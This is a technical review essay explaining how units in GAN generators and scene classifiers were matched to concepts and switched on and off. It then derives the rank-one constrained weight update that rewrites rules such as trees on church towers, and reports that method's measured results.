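# Rewriting rules inside image generators and classifiers, and how the method became fact editing in language models

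## Image networks and the first experiments that switched their units on and off

Model rewriting, or model editing, means changing what a trained neural network does by altering some of its stored numbers directly, without training it again on a new collection of examples. An early case involves a network that draws churches. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, altered one layer of it, and from then on the churches it produced had treetops growing out of their towers. The researchers had not retouched any picture. They had changed the network, so the effect carried over to churches it had not yet drawn, and they had no collection of tree-topped churches to train on. (Such a tower does exist. Bau, in *Rewriting Generative Networks*, the slides of a talk on this work, starts from the tree on the Decatur courthouse tower and asks whether one can create a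 model without a data set.)

The edit to church pictures treats a layer as a memory of pairs, in which a pattern such as "top of a tower" retrieves an output such as "pointed roof", and overwrites one pair with a small, constrained change. In 2021 researchers used the same update to change how image classifiers treat a concept, and in 2022 it became the editing step of ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes single facts in GPT language models. ROME also introduced causal tracing, a technique for finding where a model holds a fact, which has a different origin. Fact editing in language models therefore descends only partly from image editing, and establishing which part takes some care. The work began a few years before that edit, with experiments that switched units of an image network on and off without changing any weights.

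### Generators, classifiers and what is inside them

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish real photographs from generated images, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real photographs. After training, the generator can make new images from new random lists without the discriminator. Nobody labels the training photographs, so the generator learns to draw churches without being given any information about which pictures contain a door or a tree.

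Most of the unit experiments below use Progressive GAN, which Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. They trained both networks at low resolution first and added layers for finer detail as training went on. The tree towers come from StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) presented in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. They reworked a later, "style-based" generator to remove its characteristic blemishes.

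An image classifier takes a picture as input and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "ski resort" or "bedroom".

Both kinds of network consist largely of convolutional layers, each of which outputs a grid. In the fourth layer of the Progressive GAN, the grid has 8 × 8 cells, and each cell holds 512 numbers, its feature vector, which describe what belongs at that spot in the image. The same numbers also form 512 separate 8 × 8 maps, called units, each containing one number from every cell. A convolutional layer applies the same calculation at every cell, so a unit that responds to trees can do so anywhere in the image.

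The numbers in the grid are activations, and they differ for every image. The layer computes them using other numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) reasons that if activations hold the data a network is processing, the rules for processing that data must be in the weights. The later editing methods depend on this inference. A rule in this sense is a regular link between a pattern in the features and what the network then draws or predicts, such as "towers have pointed roofs".

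The usual way to change a network's weights after training is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples in small gradient steps. Fine-tuning works well with many examples but tends to fail with only a few, because a generator has so many adjustable weights that it can reproduce the few target pictures without learning the intended general change.

### Matching a unit to a concept

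Researchers had to find the units for a concept such as trees before they could switch them off, and they started with classifiers. For *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), crowd workers looked at the image patches that activated a unit most strongly and wrote down what the patches had in common. Units in early layers responded mostly to colours and simple elements, while those in later layers responded mostly to objects and whole scenes.

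Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a score. They assembled a set of images in which people had already outlined objects, parts, textures and so on. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time and marked the regions of each image where it went above that level. Then they compared the marked regions with the outlined regions for every concept using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. The score ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04, a lenient threshold.

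The standard for a match was lenient, so an arbitrary mixture of units might also meet it now and then. To test this, the researchers took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known classifier, and rotated them at random, so that each new "unit" was a blend of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer carries exactly the same information and a network that undoes the rotation afterwards classifies exactly as well. Training had, for whatever reason, aligned a fair number of human concepts with single units.

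A classifier's units respond to an image it is given, whereas a generator's units activate before the image exists and help produce it. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) therefore had the generator produce an image first, then ran a segmentation network over it. This separate model labelled each pixel with the object it belonged to, covering 336 object classes plus some parts and materials. They enlarged each unit's small activation map to the size of the image, marked the regions above a threshold, and computed the overlap with each labelled class. This time they tuned the threshold for each unit and concept so that the marked region was as informative as possible about where the object was.

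In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewing angle. In a generator of living rooms, the best sofa unit reached 0.29, so both outlines were far from perfect. Many units also matched the same kind of object. In the dining-room layer, 31 of 512 units matched tables or table parts, and in the living-room layer, 65 of 512 matched sofas. Units that match objects or their parts are most common in the middle of the network. The first layer has almost none, layers 4 to 7 have many, and from layer 10 on the units match edges, colours and materials.

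The researchers also compared the labels with people's descriptions. They collected 3,728 descriptions for the 512 units of one layer, and for 201 units at least half of the annotators used the same word. The automatic method gave confident labels to 154 of those 201 units, and in a second round most raters judged the label accurate for 149 of them. In one of the five failures, people had called a unit "sofa" after looking at its top 20 images, while the method looked at 1,000 images and counted more ceilings. That failure seems to come more from the small sample people saw than from the method. A bigger gap is that people agreed on a description for only 201 of the 512 units.

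### Switching units off and on

Overlap is only correlation, since a unit might fire wherever trees appear and contribute nothing to drawing them. To test whether units affected the image, Bau and colleagues let the generator compute as usual up to a chosen layer, overwrote the activations of a chosen set of units while leaving the others unchanged, and let the remaining layers finish the image. They ablated units by setting them to zero and inserted them by setting each to its average activation at places where the object is present.

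The effect of a set of units on an object is then a difference between two averages:

effect = (average share of object pixels with the units forced on) − (average share with the units at zero)

The researchers used the segmentation network to count each object's pixels and averaged the results over many images and locations. To make rare objects comparable with common ones, they took the difference between the object's share of pixels with the units inserted and with them ablated, then divided it by the object's usual share. As a made-up example, suppose trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, inserting the units raises that to 25%, and ablating them lowers it to 4%. The effect is then (25 − 4) / 10 = 2.1.

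There are too many ways to pick 20 units out of 512 to try them all, so the researchers gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the intervention acts on it. They started these numbers from the overlap scores, then used gradient steps to adjust them towards the largest effect, with a penalty that kept most of them low. At the end they kept the 20 units with the highest numbers. Switching off the units picked this way removed more trees than switching off the units with the best overlap, so a unit's overlap score does not fully predict its effect on the image.

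In a generator of conference rooms, zeroing the right 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from the images, but tables and chairs only shrank. Windows were about as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. The researchers suggest that an object is harder to remove when scenes in the training pictures rarely lack it, as with chairs in conference rooms. This is a sensible hypothesis, but they did not test it separately.

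Switching units off could also repair images. A person looked at the ten images that activated each unit most and, in about ten minutes, flagged 20 units in one layer that went with visible blemishes. Zeroing them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Crowd workers favoured the repaired images in 72.4% of judgements, against 49.9% for the random control. The control makes the result convincing, but the researchers measured the distance on images in which the flagged units were highly active, so the average image probably improved less.

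Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) also measured tree removal in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. Across 10,000 generated church scenes, zeroing the 20 units that overlapped most with trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. So the generator had computed, at least in outline, parts of the building that the finished picture would have hidden. But almost half of the tree pixels remained, so those 20 units don't account for everything the generator uses to draw trees. Similarly, a single window unit in the kitchen generator predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, but some images had large windows even when the unit was inactive.

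### Doors on walls, no doors in the sky

In the most suggestive experiment, Bau and colleagues tried to insert doors into generated images of churches. They set 20 door-causing units in the generator's fourth layer to the same fixed values at one cell of the grid, and repeated this in different places and different images.

Switching on the same units made a door appear on a building, but not in the sky or on a tree. The door's size, orientation, material and style fitted the particular building. Spots with a window or bricks worked especially well. The 2020 unit study repeated this at every grid location in 10,000 images and got the same pattern.

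A segmentation network trained on ordinary photographs might fail to recognise a door hanging in mid-air, but the researchers also traced the change through the later layers, which didn't depend on recognising objects. The small change at layer 4 grew from layer to layer until it peaked at layer 12, and it grew less where no visible door resulted. By the last feature layers, the change was plainly stronger near buildings than near trees or sky, which shows that the door signal does fade on its way through the network.

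The rule that doors go on walls is in the weights of the later layers, which respond to the combination of unit values at each location. The 20 door units can't contain the rule, because they had the same values everywhere. The other units describe what is at a location, such as sky, brick or foliage, and none of them alone encodes anything about doors. But their combined values differ between wall and sky, so the later layers can treat the two differently. In his thesis, Bau describes this as a computational rule that prevents doors where they would make no sense.

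That wording may be a little strong. Perhaps nothing in the network suppresses doors in the sky, and the later layers can render a door only when there is some wall around the door features. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and *GAN Dissection* ends with the mechanism as an open question: "How does the GAN suppress the signal in the later layers?" The difference matters less for editing than it might seem, because under either explanation the link between "wall" and "door" is in the network's weights and will not appear in a list of labeled units.

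### The same test on a classifier

Generators are convenient for these experiments because the result is a picture. With classifiers, researchers have to infer a unit's role from the network's mistakes. Bau and colleagues did this in the 2020 study with VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers that had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They removed some of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by setting their output to zero, without retraining the network. They then tested one class at a time, such as whether or not a photograph showed a ski resort. The test gave equal weight to both answers, so guessing would score 50%.

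The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Nobody had labelled any of these in the training data.

| Units removed (of 512) | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

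Removing 20 of the 512 units destroys nearly all of the network's ability to tell a ski resort from anything else, but barely affects the other classes. With only those 20 units left (bottom row), the network still recognises ski resorts but loses almost everything else. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class brought its accuracy down to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by about 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on held-out ones, so the ranking could not have been fitted to the test images.

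The study also found that the units that matter to many classes match human concepts best, which makes sense if many scene descriptions share parts such as "snow" or "tree". Bau calls this kind of evidence circumstantial. Removing a unit that responds to hats lowers accuracy on baseball fields and construction sites, perhaps because the network no longer detects caps and helmets, but a classifier's output doesn't show what it detects. The experiment also measures only how much a class depends on certain units, not how the later weights combine snow and mountains into "ski resort".

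### From painting with units to editing weights

The door experiment led to an application called GANPaint. A user picks a concept such as "dome" or "tree" and scribbles on a generated image. Where the user has scribbled, the program turns on 20 units for that concept, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing, and the generator then computes the pixels.

In *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020) extended this to real photographs. To edit a photograph, one needs activations from which the generator reproduces it, but usually none do so exactly. Chairs shift, lamps vanish and colours change. The researchers therefore adapted the generator to each photograph. They kept the early layers unchanged, since those determine which objects go where, and trained a small extra network to slightly adjust the outputs of the later layers until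 everything outside the brushed area matched the original. Each edit took about 30 seconds on a graphics processor.

Two results from that project bear on later work. The researchers also tried adjusting the generator's weights until it reproduced the photograph, but this overfitted. The pictures showed artifacts after an edit, and crowd workers preferred them to the main method's in only 33.1% of paired comparisons. Weights that are free to move in any direction will fit a single target and damage other behaviour. The second result was that when a user erased all the chairs from a room, distorted pieces that looked like chair legs remained, because the units associated with chairs don't represent everything about chairs and also represent other things.

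An imperfect match between units and concepts might improve with better selection. A harder limit lies in what a switch can do. Force some units on at a chosen spot, and one image changes. The next random vector gives a church with no memory of the edit. Zero the units everywhere, and the change is permanent, but it removes the feature wholesale, so that all the trees thin out, on the lawn as much as anywhere else. (It can also take other things with it. In a later comparison on unwanted watermark text, zeroing enough units to remove most of the text began to alter the buildings.)

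Making the church generator put trees on top of towers required changing the connection between its existing features for towers and trees, so that the pattern for a tower top led to leaves instead of a pointed roof. The features themselves could stay as they were. One could imitate this change by forcing tree units on at every tower top, but a person or a second program would have to find the tower tops in each image, and the generator's own rule would remain in place. Switching units also doesn't reveal which weights hold that rule. Bau asks whether, for a given rule, there is a minimal change to the weights that alters it and leaves the network's unrelated behaviour alone.

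## How one stored association in a layer is overwritten

To find such a change, Bau and colleagues used a model of memory that Kohonen and Anderson described in separate papers in 1972, in which a single matrix stores many pairs at once. Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* dealt with storing and recalling data and did not address the nervous system, while Anderson's *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* modelled one group of neurons that projects to another.

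### A memory made of one matrix

The memory holds pairs of a key k, the list of numbers that serves as a cue, and a value v, the list that should come back. To store a pair, one multiplies every entry of v by every entry of k. This gives a table of products, written v k^T, which one adds to whatever the matrix W already contains:

W = v1 k1^T + v2 k2^T + v3 k3^T + ...

To recall a value, one multiplies W by its key. Every stored pair then contributes its own value, scaled by the overlap (the dot product) between its key and the key in use:

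W k2 = v1 (k1 · k2) + v2 (k2 · k2) + v3 (k3 · k2) + ...

If the keys are orthogonal, every overlap except k2 · k2 is zero, and if they also have length one, the result is exactly v2. But a matrix with N columns can have at most N mutually orthogonal keys. When keys overlap, the result also includes scaled copies of other values, which Kohonen calls crosstalk and Anderson calls noise.

In Anderson's version, each entry of W is the strength of one connection, and it changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. No entry belongs to any one pair. Kohonen stored two 140-element patterns in 4,000 randomly placed connections, instead of the 19,600 in a complete matrix. A key that resembled one of the patterns still retrieved that pattern, with some gaps. Storing associations this way helps a memory survive damage but makes it harder to edit, because there is no single entry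 to erase.

Keys that aren't orthogonal need not cause crosstalk, though. Kohonen (1973), this time writing with Matti Ruohonen, dropped the sum of products and chose the W that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

|v1 − W k1|² + |v2 − W k2|² + |v3 − W k3|² + ...

If no key is a weighted sum of the others, W returns every value exactly. Otherwise, W minimizes the sum of squared errors. Kohonen and Ruohonen point out that this is the same calculation as an ordinary linear regression of the values on the keys.

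A small example shows the difference. If the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the values 1 and 3, W is a row of two numbers. Adding up the products of each value and its key gives W = (4, 3), which returns 4 and 7 for the two keys. Least squares gives W = (1, 2), which returns the stored values, 1 and 3.

In his thesis, Bau credits the "optimal" linear associative model to the two 1972 papers, which is slightly wrong. The least-squares memory comes from the 1973 paper. Anderson does use the word "optimal", but for the coding that gives the most signal for the least noise. When Bau (2020) announced the image work, he described a layer as an "optimal linear associative memory". He needed the least-squares version because the derivation of the edit starts from it.

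For that derivation, put all the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and all the values as the columns of V. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives the equation that the least-squares matrix W0 has to satisfy:

W0 K K^T = V K^T

The square matrix C = K K^T contains the statistics of the keys, namely how strongly each feature appears in them and which features appear together.

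### A convolution as a lookup table

A convolutional layer doesn't look much like this memory at first. Bau and colleagues use the example of a layer that takes in 512 numbers per grid cell and outputs 256, using a 3 × 3 window. Its weights form a block of 256 × 512 × 3 × 3 numbers. People usually describe the calculation from the output side, where each output cell adds up contributions from the nine input cells in its window.

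The same calculation can be described from the input side. The 512 numbers in one input cell contribute to nine output cells of 256 numbers each, or 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 numbers in total. The weights can therefore be rearranged into a matrix W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns. The key k is the feature vector at one input cell, and the value v = W k is the 3 × 3 patch of output that this cell contributes. The rearrangement does not change any weight, and adding the overlapping patches together gives the same layer output as before.

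One can treat any matrix as a memory in the algebraic sense. In his thesis, Bau hypothesises that its keys also correspond to things a person would recognise, which has to be tested empirically. The first evidence is a handful of pictures from the church generator. Cells in different images whose features closely match a chosen key tend to show similar things, and a single value, rendered with every other cell set to zero, draws shapes in a small region. There are too few pictures to establish how often this holds.

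### Deriving the update

Bau and colleagues first look for new weights that make a few hand-edited images come out as specified while changing all other images as little as possible. Minimising the weighted sum of the two errors over all the generator's weights works badly, for the same reason that fine-tuning on a few pictures does. So they change only one layer and compare its output features instead of finished images. For the layer described above, this still leaves 2,304 × 512 weights, about 1.18 million, to determine from perhaps a single example. Treating the layer as a memory restricts the change much further.

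Let k* be the key whose value is to change, and v* the new value. The new matrix W1 should return v* exactly and otherwise keep the error on the old pairs as low as possible:

minimise |V − W K|², subject to W k* = v*

Lagrange multipliers, the textbook method for minimising under a constraint, turn this into the old least-squares equation with one extra term:

W1 C = V K^T + Λ k*^T

Here Λ is a column of unknown numbers, one for each row of W. The old weights satisfy W0 C = V K^T, so V K^T can be replaced by W0 C. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C then gives

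W1 = W0 + Λ (C^-1 k*)^T

(C has an inverse as long as the keys between them use every input dimension.) The vector d = C^-1 k* is the update direction. Every row of the change is a multiple of d, which makes this a rank-one update. Only the multiples in Λ remain to be found, and they follow from the requirement that W1 k* = v*:

Λ = (v* − W0 k*) / (d^T k*)

The numerator is the difference between the desired value and the layer's current output, and the denominator is a single number. Bau and colleagues write this step as a block of linear equations, which has the same solution.

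The new value v* affects only Λ. The direction depends on the key and C, so one can compute C once for a layer and reuse it for every later edit.

Dividing by C steers the change away from features that ordinary keys use heavily. Suppose k* has the value 2 in each of two features. Over ordinary keys, the first feature has a mean square of 4 and the second has a mean square of 0.04, and the off-diagonal entries of C are zero. Then d = (2/4, 2/0.04) = (0.5, 50), so nearly all of the change falls on the second feature, which ordinary keys hardly use.

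There is an obvious gap in this argument. Nobody trained the generator's layer by least squares on a list of pairs, so there is no V to preserve. But one can simply take the layer's present outputs as the old values and set V = W0 K. The old weights then satisfy the least-squares equation with zero error, and the quantity to minimise becomes

|(W0 − W) K|²

which is the total squared change in the layer's linear output over ordinary keys. The solution is the same formula. The update therefore disturbs ordinary keys as little as any change that meets the constraint, whether or not the layer was ever a least-squares memory in a historical sense. This is also close to what Bau and colleagues wanted at the outset, since their term for side effects is the average squared change in the layer's output.

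However, this protection depends on the sample of keys used to compute C. Something that appears in one image out of ten thousand adds almost nothing to C, so the formula barely protects it.

### A worked example

The small memory from before, W0 = (1, 2), returns 1 for the key (1, 0) and 3 for the key (1, 1). In this example, the edit should change the output for (1, 0) to 5.

The key statistics C have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the inverse by k* = (1, 0) gives d = (1, −1). The gap is 5 − 1 = 4 and d^T k* = 1, so Λ = 4, and

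W1 = (1, 2) + 4 × (1, −1) = (5, −2)

The output for (1, 0) is now 5, and the output for (1, 1) is still 5 − 2 = 3. The direction (1, −1) is orthogonal to (1, 1), so any change along it leaves the output for (1, 1) the same. The more obvious edit would add the change along k* itself, giving W = (5, 2). This also returns 5 for (1, 0), but it raises the output for (1, 1) from 3 to 7.

If we add a third ordinary key, (0, 1), for which W0 returns 2, the rows of C become (2, 1) and (1, 2), the direction becomes (2/3, −1/3), and d^T k* = 2/3. So Λ = 4 / (2/3) = 6 and W1 = (5, 0). The output for (1, 0) is still 5, but the outputs for the other two keys change by +2 and −2.

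| Weights | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Squared change on the last two keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Changed along k*: (5, 2) | 5 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Update protecting (1, 1) only: (5, −2) | 5 | 3 | −2 | 16 |
| Update protecting both: (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

No choice of two numbers could do better. The first entry must be 5 for the key (1, 0) to give 5, and the one remaining entry can't keep both other outputs unchanged. The least-squares update spreads the error across those outputs and halves the total.

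A real layer is in the same position. With 512 columns it can hold at most 512 independent keys, and a grid of 8 × 8 cells supplies 64 keys per image, so nine images already supply more than that. In general some damage to other behaviour is therefore unavoidable. For the linear case one can even write down how much. The total squared change over all the keys counted in C, including k* if it is among them, comes to

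|v* − W0 k*|² / (k*^T C^-1 k*)

In the example with three keys this is 16 / (2/3) = 24, of which 16 is the intended change at k* and 8 is the side effect. A larger requested change raises the total. The total is lower when k* is unusual relative to the keys summarized in C, because the edit can then use a direction that other keys barely use. An edit to something distinctive should therefore disturb the rest of the image less than an edit to something whose features appear throughout the image.

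### Biases, thresholds and several keys at once

The closed form for Λ holds only if the layer is just a matrix. In a generator, the block that contains the matrix also has biases, a step that sets negative numbers to zero, normalisation, and in StyleGAN2 a "style" step that rescales the features differently for each image. Bau and colleagues keep the update direction from the linear case but find Λ by gradient descent instead of the formula. They search for the Λ that brings f(k*; W0 + Λ d^T) as close as possible to v*, where f(k; W) is the output of the whole block. For the example layer, the search has 2,304 free numbers instead of 1.18 million.

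They reason that d concerns the input side of the matrix, while the further steps act on its output. This is a sensible reason to keep the direction, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to the result of those steps. The update still disturbs the product W k as little as possible for the size of the change it makes, but the later steps can reduce or amplify that disturbance, and C contains no information about them.

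In their main experiments, they update all the layer's weights with ordinary gradient steps instead of optimising Λ directly. After every ten steps, they project the accumulated change back onto the allowed set by keeping only the part of each row that lies along d. A run takes 2,001 steps, with one more projection at the end. Both procedures search the same set of matrices but may end at different ones.

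An edit also rarely concerns a single cell. In their program the user copies an object from one generated image and pastes it into another. The program scales the copied region down to the layer's grid and reads off the layer's output there, which supplies the new values V*. The features that enter the layer at the pasted spot supply the keys K*. If the region covers S cells, there are S keys, each with its own direction C^-1 k, and the change takes the form

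W = W0 + Λ D^T

where D has the S directions as columns and Λ now has S columns as well. More directions allow a closer match to the pasted object. They also loosen the restriction, and with 512 independent directions it would disappear altogether.

### From marked regions to one direction

One pasted example doesn't determine how far the edit should reach. If the user pastes a hat onto a brown horse facing left, the rule could apply to horses' heads, to brown horses, or to horses facing left. So the user marks similar regions in a few more images, such as the heads of other horses, and the program takes the update direction from the features in those context regions. This yields many keys, which the program must reduce to a few directions, usually one.

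Bau and colleagues whiten the marked keys before looking for their main direction, because the direction in which the raw keys are largest might only reflect features that are large everywhere. They multiply each key by Z = C^-1/2, which rescales and mixes the features so that ordinary keys have the same mean square in every direction. Any direction in which the marked keys are still large is then unusual for the layer. The program finds the unit vector q along which the whitened marked keys have the largest total squared length (the leading eigenvector of K' K'^T, where K' holds these whitened keys) and converts it back to the original features as d = Z q.

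Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the user has marked two cells with the keys (2, 1) and (2, 2). Whitening with Z halves the first feature, giving (1, 1) and (1, 2). The best single direction for the whitened keys is proportional to (1, 1.62) and captures about 98% of their total squared length. Multiplying it by Z again gives d, which is proportional to (0.5, 1.62). With only one marked key k*, the leading direction is Z k*, so d is proportional to Z Z k* = C^-1 k*, the same direction as in the derivation.

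Bau and colleagues justify the choice in terms of information. They model ordinary features as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with covariance C and calculate how long a message must be to describe the marked features in a code designed for the ordinary ones. Up to a constant, the message length depends on the squared length of the whitened keys, so dropping the directions in which the keys have the least squared length loses the least information. Real features surely don't follow a Gaussian exactly, so I read this as a principled way to pick a direction rather than a proof that it is the right one.

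The same criterion can also rank single units. If one keeps only the diagonal of C, which ignores the links between features, and allows only single units as directions, the best units are those whose mean square activation in the marked regions is highest relative to their usual mean square activation. Bau and colleagues used this ranking to choose which units to switch off when they compared their edit with the older method on watermark text.

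With a single direction, the effect of an edit on the matrix's output is easy to describe. At every cell of every image, the output changes by

Λ × (d · k)

The pattern Λ is the same in every cell, scaled by d · k, which measures how well the cell's features match the direction d. The edit therefore applies to new images without anyone having to find the tower tops in them. Because there is no threshold, a cell that matches slightly gets a faint version of the change, and a cell with a negative match gets the reverse, unless later steps of the network suppress it. Bau and colleagues also used the match with d to choose pictures for their appendix, which shows the twelve highest-scoring images from a random 1,000. These are the cases most relevant to the edit, not typical output.

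### Can one treat a cell as a separate lookup?

The derivation treats each cell as a separate lookup, but a 3 × 3 window makes neighbouring patches overlap, and away from the border every output cell is the sum of nine contributions. If the network draws an object only by combining several neighbouring cells, overwriting the value for one key changes a fragment that means little by itself. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one can view a convolution either as a calculation that combines neighbours to form edges, textures and shapes, or as a memory of many independent mappings. The memory view suits layers in which neighbouring cells don't depend much on each other.

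To find such layers, they took small patches of a layer's feature map and rendered each one without the features around it. They then used the Fréchet Inception Distance to compare the results with patches of the same size cropped from complete generated images. A low distance means that patches look much the same with or without their surroundings. Based on this test, they judged layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and layers 4 and up of Progressive GAN most suitable for editing.

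The distance compares two whole collections of patches, so a low value doesn't show that each patch draws the same object alone as it does in context. Bau and colleagues report that patches usually do, and support this with sample images of churches and kitchens. The test also doesn't change any weights. It can rule out layers where the memory view is plainly wrong, but only measurements on the edited images can show whether an edit in one of the remaining layers affects only its target.

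In StyleGAN2, layer numbers refer to feature maps, and feature map n is the output of convolutional layer n − 1. The edits that Bau and colleagues measured on churches changed convolutional layer 7, which turns feature map 7 into feature map 8. Those on faces changed convolutional layer 9, which turns feature map 9 into feature map 10. All four feature maps are within the range 6 to 11.

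## Rewriting a GAN: trees on towers, hats on horses, watermarks and reflections

Bau and colleagues built a copy-and-paste program that lets a person make such an edit with only a few brush strokes. In one example, the user changes a StyleGAN2 generator that draws horses into one that draws horses in hats.

### One edit, step by step

The user scrolls through generated pictures, finds a rider wearing a helmet, and brushes over the helmet to copy it. The user then pastes it onto a horse's head in another picture and marks the heads of four other horses to show where else the change should apply. The program computes new weights for one layer in about eight seconds on a single graphics card.

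In terms of the memory, the helmet supplies the value, the features at the pasted spot supply the key, and the four marked heads determine the update direction. The edited generator then puts hats on horses of other colours, sizes and poses, in pictures that did not exist when the user made the edit. Bau and colleagues state that the training photographs contain no horses in hats and that the original generator draws none, so the edit doesn't simply make a rare kind of picture more common. (With two million horse photographs, a few hats could have gone unnoticed.)

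Each edit adds a change to the weights, so a user can make several in a row. In the slides of a talk, Bau (2020) writes the church generator as the original weights plus three changes, which remove watermark text, add people in front of the buildings, and grow trees from the towers. Other edits replaced the main window of a church with blank wall, removed earrings, gave children eyebrows as bushy as a moustache, and lengthened horses' tails. The new tails differ in colour and shape to suit each horse.

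The evidence for most of these edits is a page of sample pictures. For three others, Bau and colleagues measured the result.

### Measuring domes and smiles

Bau and colleagues measured three edits, testing each on 10,000 generated images. Two changed the domes in the church generator's images, one into pointed spires and the other into trees. The third gave the people in a face generator's images an open-mouthed smile.

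To measure efficacy on domes, they ran a segmentation network before and after the edit and, according to the appendix, counted the pixels that had changed from "dome" to "building" or "tree". This measure is crude, because a dome that turned into a flat roof would presumably count as a successful spire. For faces, they used a smile classifier to count smiling faces.

To measure side effects, they masked out the domes or mouths and compared the rest of each image with the original, using LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced this score in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. LPIPS feeds both images to an image classifier and compares the activations instead of the pixels, with weights chosen to match human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean larger visible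 differences. In the paper's tests, the activations of ordinary classifiers agreed with human judgements 67 to 69% of the time. This is better than it looks, because people also disagree with each other. If four out of five people choose the same image, a randomly chosen person is expected to score only 68%.

Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge how realistic the edits looked. For each alternative method, they made 500 pairs of images, each showing the same picture edited in two ways, and two workers chose the more realistic image in each pair. The comparison did not include the tree edit, which is meant to look unrealistic.

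They compared their edit with three kinds of alternative:

- Fine-tuning all the generator's weights on the example.
- Training all the weights of a single layer, with no restriction on the direction of the change.
- Leaving the generator alone and transferring pixels. An alignment program called Neural Best-Buddies finds matching points in two images, and the pasted object is then warped to fit each new picture, with or without blending at the edges.

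They also tested two variants of their method. One solves for the multiples Λ directly instead of training the layer and projecting the change back onto the allowed directions. The other takes the direction from only the pasted image, without the extra marked regions. Each table cell gives the efficacy, followed in brackets by the LPIPS score outside the edited region.

| Method | Dome to spire | Dome to tree | Smiling faces |
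|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained edit | 92.03% (0.02) | 48.65% (0.03) | 84.37% (0.04) |
| Variant: solve for Λ directly | 80.03% (0.10) | 59.43% (0.13) | 87.44% (0.14) |
| Variant: direction from one image | 90.14% (0.04) | 39.72% (0.03) | 82.12% (0.05) |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% (0.29) | 41.32% (0.45) | 90.94% (0.30) |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.16% (0.36) | 10.16% (0.31) | 85.78% (0.40) |
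| Pixel transfer, direct copying | 69.99% (0.08) | 46.44% (0.09) | 94.81% (0.32) |
| Pixel transfer, blended | 69.63% (0.08) | 31.18% (0.09) | 93.51% (0.32) |
| Unmodified generator | n/a | n/a | 78.37% |

The constrained edit is best compared with the one that trains the same layer in any direction, because they share a goal and differ mainly in the restriction. In the spire edit, the restriction raises efficacy from 80.69% to 92.03% and lowers LPIPS from 0.29 to 0.02. Fine-tuning all the weights changes less than half of the dome pixels and alters the rest of the picture more than any other method. Bau and colleagues had predicted this overfitting.

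The 92.03% does not come from overwriting a single entry of the memory, though. The spire edit had rank ten, so the weights could change along ten directions. The tree edit had rank one and changed 48.65% of the dome pixels. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, describe the method as one that lets a user replace all domes with trees. That is the aim, but the measured result is about half. (The number also doesn't distinguish between half of the domes turning completely into trees and every dome turning halfway.)

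For smiles, the constrained edit is the weakest of the main methods. The original generator already drew smiles on 78.37% of faces, and the edit raised this to 84.37%, a net gain of about 28% of the faces that were not smiling before. Copying pixels gained about 76% of them, but it also changed the rest of the face much more, with an LPIPS of 0.32 against 0.04 for the constrained edit, and workers found its pictures more realistic in only 9.8% of comparisons. Whether the small, clean change is better depends on what the user wants, but it would not suit someone who needs every face to smile.

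The workers preferred the unmodified faces to the edited ones in 50.9% of comparisons, which is close to chance. They preferred the unmodified churches in 63.8%, so adding the spires made the images look worse. The constrained edit still did much better than pixel transfer, which workers preferred in only 8.9% of church comparisons without blending and 12.2% with it. They preferred the fine-tuned churches to the constrained edit in 27.1%.

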